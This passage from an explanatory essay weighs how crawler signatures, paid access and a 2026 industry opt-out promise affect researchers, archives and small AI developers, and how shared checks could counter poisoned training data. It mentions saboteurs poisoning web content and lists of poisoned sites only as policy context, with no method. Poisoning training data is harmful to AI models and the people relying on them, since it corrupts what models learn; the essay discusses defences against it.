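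Charging for access can also make the open web affordable only to companies. Noble warns about an IETF project that would let crawlers prove their identity with cryptographic signatures. Websites could use the signatures to stop abusive bots, but they could also admit only crawlers on a paid list, shutting out researchers, archivists and start-ups. The same technology could let a publisher charge OpenAI and admit a university for free. *AI is eating your journalism* explains that Cloudflare's payment system already lets publishers choose which crawlers to charge, block or admit at no cost. Researchers will therefore keep their access only if publishers take the trouble to exempt them.

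Publishers would avoid much of that trouble if they had a clear way to refuse only AI training. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) reports that large AI companies promised in October 2026 to honour a single standard instruction in place of separate commands for each bot. If they keep the promise, a newspaper could refuse training without blocking every unfamiliar crawler. It might still block the Internet Archive, though, unless it trusted AI companies not to collect its articles there.

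For small developers, the remedies differ most in how easily the work can be shared. One group can compute hashes, run a public collection of code or maintain a list of poisoned sites, and everyone else can use the results for free. A licence usually benefits only the company that pays for it. Saboteurs and publishers who want to avoid harming universities and archives could support the shared checks and offer free research licences. Large developers could also pay for the checks, but a company with a good private substitute has less reason to repair the shared corpus, and may even gain if smaller competitors have to rely on a worse one.
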